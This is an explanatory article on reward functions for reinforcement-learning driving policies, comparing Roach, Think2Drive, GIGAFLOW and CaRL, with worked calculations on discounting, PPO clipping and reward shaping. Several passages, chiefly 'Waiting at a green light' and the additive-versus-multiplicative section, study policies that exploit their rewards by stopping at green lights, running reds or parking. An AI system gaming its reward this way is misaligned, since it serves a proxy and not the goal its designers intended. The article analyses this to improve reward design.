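# Simple and composite rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning for driving

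## How a driving policy learns from reward, and what scaling means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher numbers. In research on automated driving, the program is usually a neural network that controls a simulated car, and the reward function is the rule that produces the number. Since about 2020, the leading systems of this kind in CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator, have used composite rewards, which add up weighted terms for speed, lane position, heading and comfort. Work from 2024 and 2025 reports strong driving from much simpler rewards based on progress along the route and on infractions, the driving errors that a reward or benchmark counts. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report that a popular composite reward failed when they increased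 the mini-batch size, a setting of the training algorithm, while their own simpler reward did better.

### The training loop

The simulator advances time in steps. Jaeger and colleagues use ten per simulated second to train their system, CaRL. At each step the network, or policy, receives an observation. For CaRL this is a 256-by-256-pixel overhead image of the surroundings, with separate layers for the road, lane markings, traffic lights and other road users, plus a few numbers such as the car's own speed. The policy turns the observation into a probability distribution over actions (a steering value and a throttle-or-brake value). During training, the action is drawn at random from that distribution so that the car keeps trying small variations. The simulator then moves the scene forward by a tenth of a second, and the reward function computes the reward. The loop repeats until the episode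 ends, for instance when the car finishes its route or commits a terminal infraction, which is one that ends the episode immediately.

Training tries to maximise the discounted sum of these numbers, called the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and CaRL uses 0.99. A reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its undiscounted value, and a reward 300 steps away for about 5%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the return is equivalent to roughly 100 undiscounted steps, a horizon of about ten seconds at ten steps a second. The horizon depends on the length of a step as much as on γ. With steps of 0.3 seconds, the same γ would give a horizon of about 30 seconds.

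CaRL's reward contains no bonus for arriving early because, as Jaeger and colleagues explain, discounting already makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes. Discounting can also teach a policy to run red lights. Waiting at a light delays all the reward available beyond the junction, so if the wait is long enough, running the light gives a higher discounted return. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) kept every red light to ten seconds or less when training their policy in Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator, as described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

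### From reward to a changed network

Policy gradient methods convert what happened in the simulator into a change of the network's weights, θ. The basic estimate is an average over samples:

$$\hat g = \text{average of } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the result was than the policy's usual result from the same situation. A second network, the critic, estimates the usual result as V, the expected future return. Over a single step the advantage is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and practical systems blend estimates over many steps. If the critic estimated a return of 5 and braking led to 5.5, the update makes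 braking slightly more likely.

A large step in this direction can wreck the policy, since the data describe only how the old policy drove. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the systems in this field, limits the damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the plain objective with a clipped one. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

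$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

CaRL uses ε = 0.1. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20, raising it to 0.22 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the action had a negative advantage instead, lowering its probability below 0.18 would gain nothing. The minimum in the formula preserves the full gradient for corrections, such as lowering the probability of a bad action that has since become more likely. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

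PPO works in rounds. Several simulators run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and their samples form a batch. The algorithm shuffles the batch, splits it into mini-batches and updates the weights once per mini-batch, using the gradient averaged over its samples. After a few passes through the batch, called epochs, it discards the data and collects more with the updated policy. If the samples were independent, the random error of the averaged gradient would shrink with the square root of the mini-batch size, so going from 256 to 16,384 samples would cut the error to an eighth. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring moments of one drive resemble each other.

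### The simulated world

CARLA simulates 3D towns in a game engine, with routes of a kilometre or more and scripted hazards such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. This detail slows the simulation, so *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) rates simulators of this type as less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning. nuPlan reconstructs 15-second scenes from real drives on a flat map, where the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple car-following rule. The Waymo-based simulators (Nocturne, Waymax and GPUDrive) start from nine-second recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and also move boxes around a map. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 2,000 steps per second, and *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports over a million on a graphics processor (GPU). GIGAFLOW uses no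 recordings. Its cars drive between random points on distorted copies of CARLA's maps.

Most of these policies do privileged planning, in which the simulator gives them the true positions and speeds of other road users instead of camera images. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a perception system could realistically supply the same inputs, though less accurately. *Pictura* (2026), by contrast, argues that very few on-board sensors, if any, could deliver the state on which GIGAFLOW's cars act. Privileged inputs can still be limited. GIGAFLOW's training gives each car at most the 20 nearest road users and hides their goals, and Nocturne restricts the driver's view to a cone of 120 degrees and 80 metres, minus whatever other vehicles block. Good scores under these conditions are evidence about planning, but they do not show how well a car would drive from its own sensors.

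The systems also differ in who drives the other cars. CaRL trains one car among traffic that the simulator controls. Nocturne, GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW use self-play, in which copies of the learning policy also drive the other vehicles, each with its own observation and reward. In Nocturne, up to 20 vehicles per scene learn, and any others replay their recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the attraction of self-play as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic improves along with the policy and harder encounters arise without anybody designing them. But a self-play reward also shapes how the surrounding traffic behaves, which CaRL's reward does not.

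### Two scores and a trap

CARLA's main metric is the Driving Score (DS). It is route completion, the percentage of the planned route that the car has driven, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Jaeger and colleagues give 0.65 as the median factor, so a car that covers 80% of its route and commits two infractions with that factor scores 80 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 34.

nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) also runs from 0 to 100. It multiplies a set of pass-or-fail checks, among them at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area, by a weighted average of four graded scores: progress, time to collision, speed compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A drive with 90% progress, no comfort at all and full marks elsewhere gets (450 + 500 + 400 + 0)/16, or about 84, provided it passes every check. A collision brings it to zero. The practical ceiling lies below 100. When Jaeger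 and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths exactly, the result was 96.4 among cars that repeat their recordings and only 82.0 among cars that react, because the replayed driver cannot respond to traffic that no longer moves as it did on the day. A CLS without its traffic mode tells the reader little.

Scores on CARLA's longest6 and longest6 v2 benchmarks cannot be compared, despite the similar names. Longest6 is a set of 36 routes from the first version of CARLA's leaderboard. Jaeger and colleagues converted it to version 2.0 as longest6 v2, where background traffic reaches 80 km/h, two to three times faster than before. GIGAFLOW's published CARLA results come from the older leaderboard and CaRL's from v2, so the two systems have no CARLA score in common, though both have a CLS.

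### What grows when training scales up

"Scale" in this literature can mean the total number of samples, the number of simulators running in parallel, the mini-batch size, the variety of scenes or the number of cars that learn at once. The table compares CaRL, GIGAFLOW and Roach on four of these. Roach is the earlier CARLA planner that Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt as a baseline. The GIGAFLOW column is based on Cusumano-Towner and colleagues.

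| | Roach | CaRL in CARLA | CaRL in nuPlan | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the whole run | 10 million | 300 million | 500 million | over 1 trillion |
| Parallel simulated worlds | 6 | 128 | 512 | 38,400 |
| Mini-batch size | 256 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 256,000 |
| Learning road users per world | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 150 |

The sample counts in the top row are not directly comparable. A GIGAFLOW world with 100 cars yields 100 samples per time step, and Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these carry as much information as 100 separate moments of driving. GIGAFLOW's simulator is also much faster, so it could train on its larger number of samples in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. CaRL's CARLA run took a week, also on a single eight-GPU machine.

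A policy can memorise a small set of scenes, so the number and variety of training scenes matter. CARLA comes with few hand-made scenarios, so Jaeger and colleagues wrote a script that generates one-kilometre routes with up to ten hazards each. For nuPlan they used 269,075 recorded scenes. GPUDrive's published agents learned on 1,000 scenes, while GIGAFLOW has only eight base maps with 136 km of road and randomises starts, goals, traffic lights and vehicle types to add variety.

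Mini-batch size and the number of parallel simulators grow together. CARLA is slow. On one GPU, Jaeger and colleagues' training code processed at most 144 samples per second, and at that rate 300 million samples would take 24 days. Running more simulators in parallel speeds this up but also enlarges the batch, which is the number of simulators times the steps each contributes. With 128 simulators and 512 steps each, a batch has 65,536 samples. Mini-batches of 256 would then mean 256 sequential weight updates per epoch, or 768 over CaRL's three epochs, and every update after the first would use data collected by an older version of the policy. Roach does train this way, with 960 updates per batch, and it works because the learning rate (the size of each update) is very small. When Jaeger and colleagues raised that rate 25-fold and changed nothing else, Roach's DS fell from 22 to 2.

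Larger mini-batches avoid both problems. Each GPU computes the gradient on its own share of the data, the GPUs average their results, and the policy is updated once using all of them. CaRL needs 12 such updates per batch, whereas mini-batches of 256 would need 768. Another option is to keep the batch small by taking fewer steps from each simulator. CaRL takes only 32 in nuPlan, but each estimate then uses at most 3.2 seconds of driving and relies on the critic's prediction for the rest. If a reward stops working at large mini-batch sizes, it therefore rules out the most efficient way to use more hardware.

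### Four things "simple" can mean

Jaeger and colleagues use "simple rewards" in their subtitle to describe a design in which route completion is the only source of reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call GIGAFLOW's reward "minimalistic", although it sums nine terms with randomly drawn weights. The two groups are describing different kinds of simplicity, of which there are at least four.

Rewards can differ in how many terms they have and in how those terms combine. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for progress and follows the vehicle ahead too closely. Subtracting a penalty of 2 leaves it with −1 per step, so it would do better to park. Multiplying its reward by 0.5 instead leaves it with half a point per step, and driving is still better than parking. A third method is to end the episode, which forfeits whatever the car would have earned afterwards. At 1 point per step and a discount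 factor of 0.99, that is about 100 points, or ten seconds' worth of progress. The loss is close to zero for an untrained policy, which earns almost nothing, and grows as the policy improves.

Rewards can also differ in whether they specify what to achieve or how to drive. A reward for reaching the destination without a collision leaves the method open. A reward for holding a particular speed, line and angle requires somebody to write a rule for the right values at every moment, and the policy then earns points for following that rule even where it is poor.

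Finally, rewards differ in timing. Route completion rewards the car at every step in which it advances, while Nocturne and GPUDrive, by default, give a reward only when a car reaches its goal (80 points in Nocturne, 1 in GPUDrive). With a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a reward eight seconds away keeps 45% of its value and one a minute away keeps 0.2%, so rewarding only arrival suits short recorded scenes far better than CARLA's long routes. GPUDrive's reward is simple in all four respects, whereas a single term that rewarded the car at every step for matching a planner's target speed would be simple only in the number of terms.

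## Composite rewards: what they add together and why

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used a reward with one term to train what they describe as the first car to learn to drive on a real road by deep reinforcement learning. They fitted a two-seat electric Renault with a single camera and rewarded it at every step for its forward speed. The episode ended when the safety driver had to take over, so the value of a situation corresponded to the average distance the car would travel before that happened. The team rejected a reward for staying close to the centre of the lane because a car trained that way could never drive better than the human intuition behind the reward. Their system learned to follow a lane within ten episodes in simulation and in a handful on the real road.

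The task was narrow, however, as the car only had to stay in its lane on a 250-metre road. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team discarded the episode and restored the network to its state before that episode. Kendall and colleagues also pointed out that their reward, the distance driven before the first mistake, may lead a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

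Simple rewards of this kind also worked in racing and indoor navigation, but Jaeger and colleagues observe that they did so only where nothing else moved. They cite four groups, two working in CARLA and two on the racing game Gran Turismo, that reported such rewards were not enough once other vehicles were present. On an empty road, more speed is nearly always better, and a steering error ends the drive within seconds. In a city, the car must give up all reward for long periods, such as at red lights, to avoid a penalty that may come much later or not at all.

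### Rewarding the car for matching a rule

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) introduced the solution that became established in CARLA. The simulator provides the location of every lane, light and pedestrian, so a few rules can calculate the speed, position and heading the car should have. The reward measures how close the car comes to those targets. The paper's agent won the camera-only track of the CARLA Challenge, a public competition.

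The speed term is 1 when the car drives at the desired speed and falls linearly to 0 as it goes faster or slower. The desired speed is 40 km/h on a clear road and drops linearly to zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle. The position term is 0 in the middle of the lane and −1 two metres from the middle, where the episode ends. With only these two terms, the car weaved, because it received almost as much reward for swinging about the centre line as for driving straight. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore added a third term that penalises the angle between the car and the lane.

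Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, took over this reward for Roach. They built this privileged planner as a coach, which a second network that sees only camera images learns to imitate. The reward at each step is

$$r = \Big(1 - \frac{|s - s_{\text{des}}|}{6}\Big) - 0.5\,\Delta_p - \Delta_r - 0.1\,c + r_{\text{end}}$$

The terms are as follows:

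- In the speed term, s is the car's speed and $s_{\text{des}}$ the desired speed, both in metres per second. The desired speed is at most 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h, and falls linearly to zero as an obstacle gets closer.
- $\Delta_p$ is the distance in metres from the centre line of the planned route.
- $\Delta_r$ is the angle in radians between the car's heading and that line.
- c is 1 if the steering value has changed by more than 0.01 since the previous step, and 0 otherwise.
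- $r_{\text{end}}$ is 0 until the last step of the episode. It is −1 − s after a collision, a red light or a missed stop sign. It is −1 if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the centre line or moves at less than 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds.

Two parts of the formula are new. Zhang and colleagues added the steering penalty because cars still swerved, and they made the final penalty increase with speed to discourage infractions at high speed. The penalty for a crash is 7 points at 6 m/s and 2 points at 1 m/s. A car gets no reward for reaching its destination. It is given a new destination, and the episode continues until something goes wrong.

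Suppose a Roach car drives at 5 m/s where 6 is desired, 0.4 metres off centre and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) out of line, while correcting its steering. Its reward is 0.83 for speed, minus 0.20 for position, 0.05 for heading and 0.10 for steering, which comes to 0.48. A car that stands straight and centred at a red light, where the desired speed is zero, receives the full 1. Under these weights, being one metre off centre lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 3 m/s or a heading error of 29 degrees. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats combining objectives and resolving the conflicts between them as a central difficulty of reward design for driving. A sum like Roach's resolves every such conflict with the same fixed weights, whether the car is on a motorway or beside a cyclist.

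Think2Drive, which Li, Jia and colleagues published in 2024, kept the rule-based speed target but changed the learning algorithm. It trains its policy inside a world model, a network that has learned to predict what the simulator would do next and runs faster than CARLA itself. The code is not public, so Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt the system from its description and inferred several missing settings. Their version of the reward is

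$$r = r_{\text{speed}} + r_{\text{travel}} + 2\,p_{\text{deviation}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{steer}}$$

Here $r_{\text{speed}}$ is 1 minus the speed error divided by 7.5, $r_{\text{travel}}$ is the distance travelled in metres, $p_{\text{deviation}}$ is minus the distance from the route divided by 8, and $c_{\text{steer}}$ concerns steering. The target speed is the lowest of four values: 80% of the speed limit, and the speeds that the next red light, stop sign and vehicle on the route allow. Each of these last three depends on the distance d to the object:

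$$v_{\text{target}} = 0.8\, v_{\text{limit}} \cdot \frac{\text{clip}(d - m,\ 0,\ 12.5)}{12.5}$$

The margin m is 8 metres for vehicles, 4 metres for traffic lights and 2.5 metres for stop signs. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the target speed on a clear road is 40 km/h. It falls to 20 km/h when a vehicle is 14.25 metres ahead and to zero at 8 metres.

| | Toromanoff and colleagues | Roach | Think2Drive, as rebuilt |
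|---|---|---|---|
| Highest target speed | 40 km/h | 22 km/h | 80% of the limit |
| Distance from lane or route centre | −0.5 per metre | −0.5 per metre | −0.25 per metre |
| Heading error | penalty | −1 per radian | none |
| Distance travelled | none | none | +1 per metre |
| Reaching the end of the route | none | none | +1 |
| Collision or red light | −1 | −1 − speed | −1 − speed |
| Distance from centre that ends the episode | 2 m | 3.5 m | 15 m |

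### Why dense feedback helps

The argument for all these terms starts from the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a result. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian two seconds after it should have braked. At ten steps a second, some 20 actions lie between the mistake and the penalty, and a policy gradient update lowers the probability of most of them, including sensible steering corrections. The update has to be averaged over many such accidents to single out the failure to brake. Roach's speed term gives feedback immediately. If the desired speed drops to 3 m/s and the car keeps going at 6, its speed reward falls from 1 to 0.5 in the same step and recovers as soon as the car slows. The policy gets this signal on every approach to a pedestrian, whether or not it ends in a collision.

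Stopping at red lights is even harder to learn for a car rewarded only for moving. The car has to stop in the right place and stay there for many seconds, which random variation in its pedal inputs will seldom produce. When it does happen, the immediate effect is a loss of reward.

Toromanoff and colleagues tested this by training one agent with the desired speed fixed at 40 km/h, so that only the end of the episode and the penalty of −1 could teach it to brake. All the agents compared used the same pre-trained image encoder, so none had a better view of the lights. Each trained for 20 million steps, about 20 days of simulated driving, and then drove through ten scenarios of ten intersections, ten times each. The agent with the fixed target passed 31% of traffic lights without an infraction, while the best agent with the full reward passed 98%. The lights in that town are green only a quarter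 of the time, so 31% is hardly better than ignoring them. The fixed-target agent passed 42% of pedestrians without hitting them, compared with 82% for the full-reward agent. Removing the heading term did much less damage. The agent still respected 99% of lights, but its average angle to the road rose from 0.84 to 1.39 degrees.

With the target fixed, the speed term effectively rewards forward speed up to 40 km/h. The experiment therefore comes close to testing Kendall's reward in city traffic, with lane terms added, and is good evidence that such a reward was not enough for this learner. It is less certain that the result extends to other learners. Toromanoff and colleagues used a value-based algorithm, which learns to predict the return of each possible action and trains those predictions partly on its own predictions for later states. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that such algorithms have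 more trouble than PPO with rewards that give little local guidance, though they did not test this.

Composite rewards also helped agents learn to brake quickly, which mattered because CARLA is slow and research groups could collect only about 10 to 20 million samples. Zhang and colleagues write that the speed term "helps substantially" in training, and Roach reached its full performance in less than a week on one GPU. Jaeger and colleagues argue against this kind of reward, but they found that it outperformed their own simpler reward at the small mini-batch size common at the time.

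### What the rules get wrong

Jaeger and colleagues object that a reward of this type is close to imitation learning, because the car earns it by copying a rule-based planner, and that the planner's ability therefore limits the policy's. Roach's results do not support a strict limit. Roach's desired speed comes from the hazard detector of the Autopilot, a rule-based driver supplied with CARLA, yet Roach drove better than the Autopilot, with a Driving Score of 95 against 87 in one test in busy traffic. This is probably because the rules supply only part of the reward. The penalties for collisions and red lights depend on what happens in the simulator, so they apply even when the detector misses a hazard.

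The rules pass their errors on to Roach, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The detector wrongly counts vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach slows down for them on multi-lane roads. The detector also covers only a sector of about 40 degrees ahead of the car and misses whatever is to the right, and Roach tends to have collisions after right turns. In both cases the speed term rewarded the wrong speed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a better detector, or dropping the detector and computing a less artificial reward from the state of the simulation.

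The planned route causes a different problem. CARLA computes it in advance with a search algorithm that ignores traffic, and it includes lane changes at fixed points. Roach loses reward for leaving the route, and the episode ends if it strays 3.5 metres away, so the car cannot choose a lane to suit the situation. If another vehicle occupies the new lane, the car has to stop and wait, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues report that Roach frequently fails to stop and collides. The input image also contributes to this dependence on the route. When they let a policy leave the prescribed lane, it still mostly followed it, because the image showed the route as a convenient line to steer by. This changed only when they removed the route from the image everywhere except inside intersections.

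### Which terms leave the best policy unchanged

Guiding terms are much older than driving simulators, and there is a precise result about when they are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what one can add to a reward without changing which policy is best. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping term

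$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best policy as it was, whatever Φ is. The reason is that the terms cancel along the way. After T steps their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. The first part on the right shrinks to nothing over a long drive, or is zero if the designer sets the potential of a finished episode to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

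If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ = 0.99, a car 100 metres away that advances one metre receives 0.99 × (−99) + 100 = 1.99. If it then rolls back, it receives 0.99 × (−100) + 99 = 0. A car that stands still for both steps receives 1 each time, which discounts to the same total, 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, so going back and forth gains nothing over standing still.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential difference may make an inferior policy the best one. The only exceptions are multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to terms that were not potential differences.

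Roach's speed term gives the car 1 point for every step at a red light and never takes the points back, so it is not potential-based. A potential-based term could also give 1 point per step for standing there, but only if that state had a potential of −100, since staying put would then yield 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. A car arriving from a state with potential 0 would first lose 99 points. The points it could then collect by standing there forever, discounted to the moment of arrival, also total 99, so red lights would bring no net gain. Roach's car never has this initial loss, so it gains more points the longer it spends at red lights.

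Under the theorem, such a term can do harm but need not. In Roach's case, it is unclear what the terms are meant to shape. Zhang and colleagues list them as reward shaping, but without them only the final penalties would be left. The best possible score would then be 0, and a car that crept forward just often enough not to count as blocked could earn it as well as one that drove perfectly. The speed term therefore has to define the goal as well as guide the car towards it, and the goal it defines is to match the target speed, which a car can do without getting anywhere. Problems of this sort appear to be common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions, applied them to published work on reinforcement learning for driving, and found flaws in almost all of it.

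### Waiting at a green light

A small calculation, offered as an illustration and not as a measurement, shows how the speed term can make a car refuse to move. The car is standing at a light that has just turned green and will stay green for 50 steps, or five seconds, before a long red. The discount factor is 0.99, as in Roach. If the car waits, it earns nothing while the light is green, because the desired speed is 6 m/s and its own is 0. Then it earns 1 per step at the red. Discounted to the present, this is worth

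$$0.99^{50} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} \approx 60$$

If the car drives, it earns about 1 per step at best, but with a probability p of crashing at each step, after which it earns nothing. Driving is then worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - p)}$$

With a crash risk of 1% per step, this comes to about 50, before subtracting a few points for the crash penalty, so waiting is the better choice. With a risk of 0.1%, it comes to about 91, and the car should go. The two options break even at a risk of about 0.7% per step, or a crash roughly every 15 seconds. Waiting is better only for a policy that drives this badly, as every policy does early in training.

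The result also depends on how much of the green phase is left. With fewer than about nine steps left, waiting is worth more than 91, so even the careful driver earns more reward by stopping and letting the light change. Roach's inputs include the colour of the light but not the time remaining, so a policy cannot tell exactly when stopping is better. But it can slow down on the approach, which raises the chance of a red light.

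Roach's rule against blocked cars hardly discourages waiting. For a car that has just stopped, the end of the episode is 900 steps away, and at a discount of 0.99 per step, a loss of 100 points at that distance counts for about 0.01. The older design of Toromanoff and colleagues was stricter. It ended the episode for cars that were stuck with no obstacle or red light in front of them, which includes cars waiting at a green light. Think2Drive's reward also makes waiting less attractive. With a limit of 50 km/h, a stationary car at a green light loses about 0.5 points per step, while one driving at the target speed earns about 1 for speed and 1.1 for distance. On the assumptions used above, waiting would be worth about 42 and driving about 106, even at the 1% risk.

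Jaeger and colleagues saw the behaviour when they trained Roach on the newer CARLA leaderboard. They show a policy stopped at a green light after roughly 2 million samples. The behaviour later disappeared in many of the training runs, as the calculation predicts when the risk of crashing falls. But some of it remained in the finished policies. In one example, the car approaches a green light at 4 m/s, slows to 3 m/s just before it, and accelerates to 5 m/s after passing it. The same reward failed much more severely when they used larger mini-batches.

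Jaeger and colleagues presume that the policy slows the car to catch the next red light. The early behaviour is hard to explain otherwise, because a car standing at a green light gains nothing except the red that follows. The later slowing is more ambiguous. The penalty for running a red light is 1 point plus the car's speed, so a policy that cannot predict when the light will change also has a reason to approach slowly as a precaution. The paper gives individual examples rather than a count of runs, and it does not test the two explanations separately. One way to do so would be to retrain Roach without the reward for standing at a red light, while keeping the penalty for running it.

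## Route completion as the only source of reward

Waiting at a green light earns a car nothing under CaRL's reward. Jaeger and colleagues reward the car only for covering new ground on its route, and the rest of the formula can only reduce that reward or cut it off. At each time step the car receives

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_k p_{k,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each $p_{k,t}$ is a soft penalty factor that equals 1 while the car respects a constraint and is below 1 otherwise. T is deducted only at the end of an episode, and only for some infractions. The table lists the six terminal infractions used in CARLA, followed by the five soft penalties.

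| Condition | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits any object | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Red light | The car enters an intersection on red | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Stop sign | The car crosses without first slowing to 0 m/s | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| Off road | The car leaves the drivable area | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| Route deviation | The car is more than 30 metres from the route | Episode ends, T = 0 |
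| Blocked | The car stays at or below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| Outside lanes | The car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor 0 for that step |
| Lane centre | The car is off the centre line, outside intersections | Factor falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on the lane marking, for that step |
| Speeding | The car exceeds the limit | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, for that step |
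| Time to collision | A forecast shows a collision within one second | Factor 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Comfort | The car exceeds n of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | Factor 1 − n/12 for the next 500 steps |

The time-to-collision forecast moves every road user forward at constant speed in five steps of 0.2 seconds and checks whether the car's outline overlaps another. The comfort limits in CARLA are loose and allow braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The limit for nuPlan, which comes from human driving, is 4.05 m/s². Jaeger and colleagues chose loose limits so that the policy could comply, and they concede that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

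Two of the soft penalties last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, because a factor that multiplies progress has no effect while the car is stopped. A car that brakes violently to a standstill would escape a one-step comfort penalty almost entirely, but with the longer penalty it loses part of its reward after it sets off again. However, the reward then depends on a timer that is not in the policy's input. Jaeger and colleagues give the remaining time to the critic, along with other quantities that help to predict the return, such as the length of route still ahead. These extra inputs made no clear difference in a small test, where the Driving Score was 41 with them and 42 without.

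The nuPlan version keeps only collisions and leaving the road as terminal infractions, partly because the human drivers in the recordings regularly appear to cross red lights and stop signs, some of which are mislabelled. It does not count collisions while the car is stationary, since recorded traffic may drive into it. The car may stray up to half a metre from the lane centre without penalty, which gives it room to pass parked cars. It also receives a bonus for staying in the scene without an infraction, in addition to the progress reward.

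### What an infraction costs

The formula contains few large numbers, so most of an infraction's cost lies in the reward the car can no longer earn. Take a route of one kilometre, the length Jaeger and colleagues use for training, and a car driving faultlessly at 10 m/s with ten steps a second. Each step covers one metre, or 0.1% of the route, and earns 0.1 points. With the discount factor of 0.99, driving on is worth

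$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

as long as the end of the route is far enough away. Leaving the road forfeits these 10 points. A collision forfeits them and adds the deduction of 1, for a total of 11, whether the car hits a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

A time-to-collision breach halves the reward for 500 steps and costs

$$0.05 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 5$$

This loss is nearly half that from a crash, even though there was no collision. By the same calculation, breaking one comfort limit loses about 0.8 points. A three-second lane change loses about 1.5 points, because the lane-centre factor averages one half as the car moves from one centre line to the next. Unlike Roach, CaRL can therefore change lanes when doing so is useful.

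Much of the car's incentive for caution comes from the near-miss penalty, a soft penalty that covers only dangers a one-second forecast can detect. Suppose the car can pull into a gap now or wait one second for a safe one. Waiting delays all later reward by ten steps, which lowers the return by 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.96 points. If only collisions were penalized, pulling out would be the better choice up to a crash risk of 0.96/11, or nearly 9%, far more than a human driver would accept to save a second. The time-to-collision factor discourages this because the car loses 5 points for entering a gap tight enough to trigger the forecast, even if it gets through unharmed.

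For most of a minute after a first time-to-collision breach, the reward discourages further risks less than before. There is only one time-to-collision factor, so a second breach presumably restarts the 500 steps instead of halving the reward again. Ten seconds after the first breach, restarting the count would take away only about 0.06 points. A crash would also take away less, about 6 points instead of 11, because the car has only about 5 points of future reward to lose.

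### Multiplying instead of adding

Consider a reward that adds a bonus $w_k$ for every constraint the car respects, on top of its progress c:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = c + \sum_k w_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the car respects constraint k and 0 if it does not. A parked car makes no progress but breaks no rule, so c = 0 and every $v_k$ = 1, and it collects the sum of all the bonuses. A car that drives and breaks some of the rules gains its progress and loses the bonuses for those rules. Subtracting one from the other gives

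$$r_{\text{drive}} - r_{\text{park}} = c - \sum_{k\ \text{broken}} w_k$$

If penalties are subtracted from the reward for progress, driving earns more than staying parked only when the progress outweighs the broken rules. If the reward is a product, a parked car earns 0 × 1 × 1 × … = 0, because it makes no progress and breaks no rules. A moving car earns its route completion c multiplied by factors that are never negative, so it earns at least as much as the parked car until a terminal penalty applies.

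With progress worth 0.1 per step and three bonuses of 0.05 each, the additive reward gives 0.25 to a car that drives perfectly, 0.15 to a parked car and 0.10 to a beginner that drives and breaks all three rules. The best policy is still to drive, but the beginner gains by stopping. Once it has stopped, small attempts to drive lower its reward, so parking is a local optimum. If each broken rule instead halves the reward for progress, the perfect driver earns 0.1, the beginner 0.0125 and the parked car nothing, so the beginner improves its reward by continuing to drive and breaking fewer rules.

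Writing the bonuses as penalties does not solve this, because it lowers the reward of every step by the same constant, $\sum_k w_k$, and leaves the difference between driving and parking unchanged. If an infraction ends the episode, the change can also create a new problem. A careless driver now receives negative rewards at most steps, and an early crash keeps them from accumulating.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in CARLA, includes among its reward terms a small bonus for every time step without a collision. In reactive traffic, a parked car would receive this bonus as reliably as a moving one. Designers who keep an additive reward usually need another term to get the car moving. For instance, the additive reward in *CORAL* (2026) has an idle penalty that accumulates while the car stands still.

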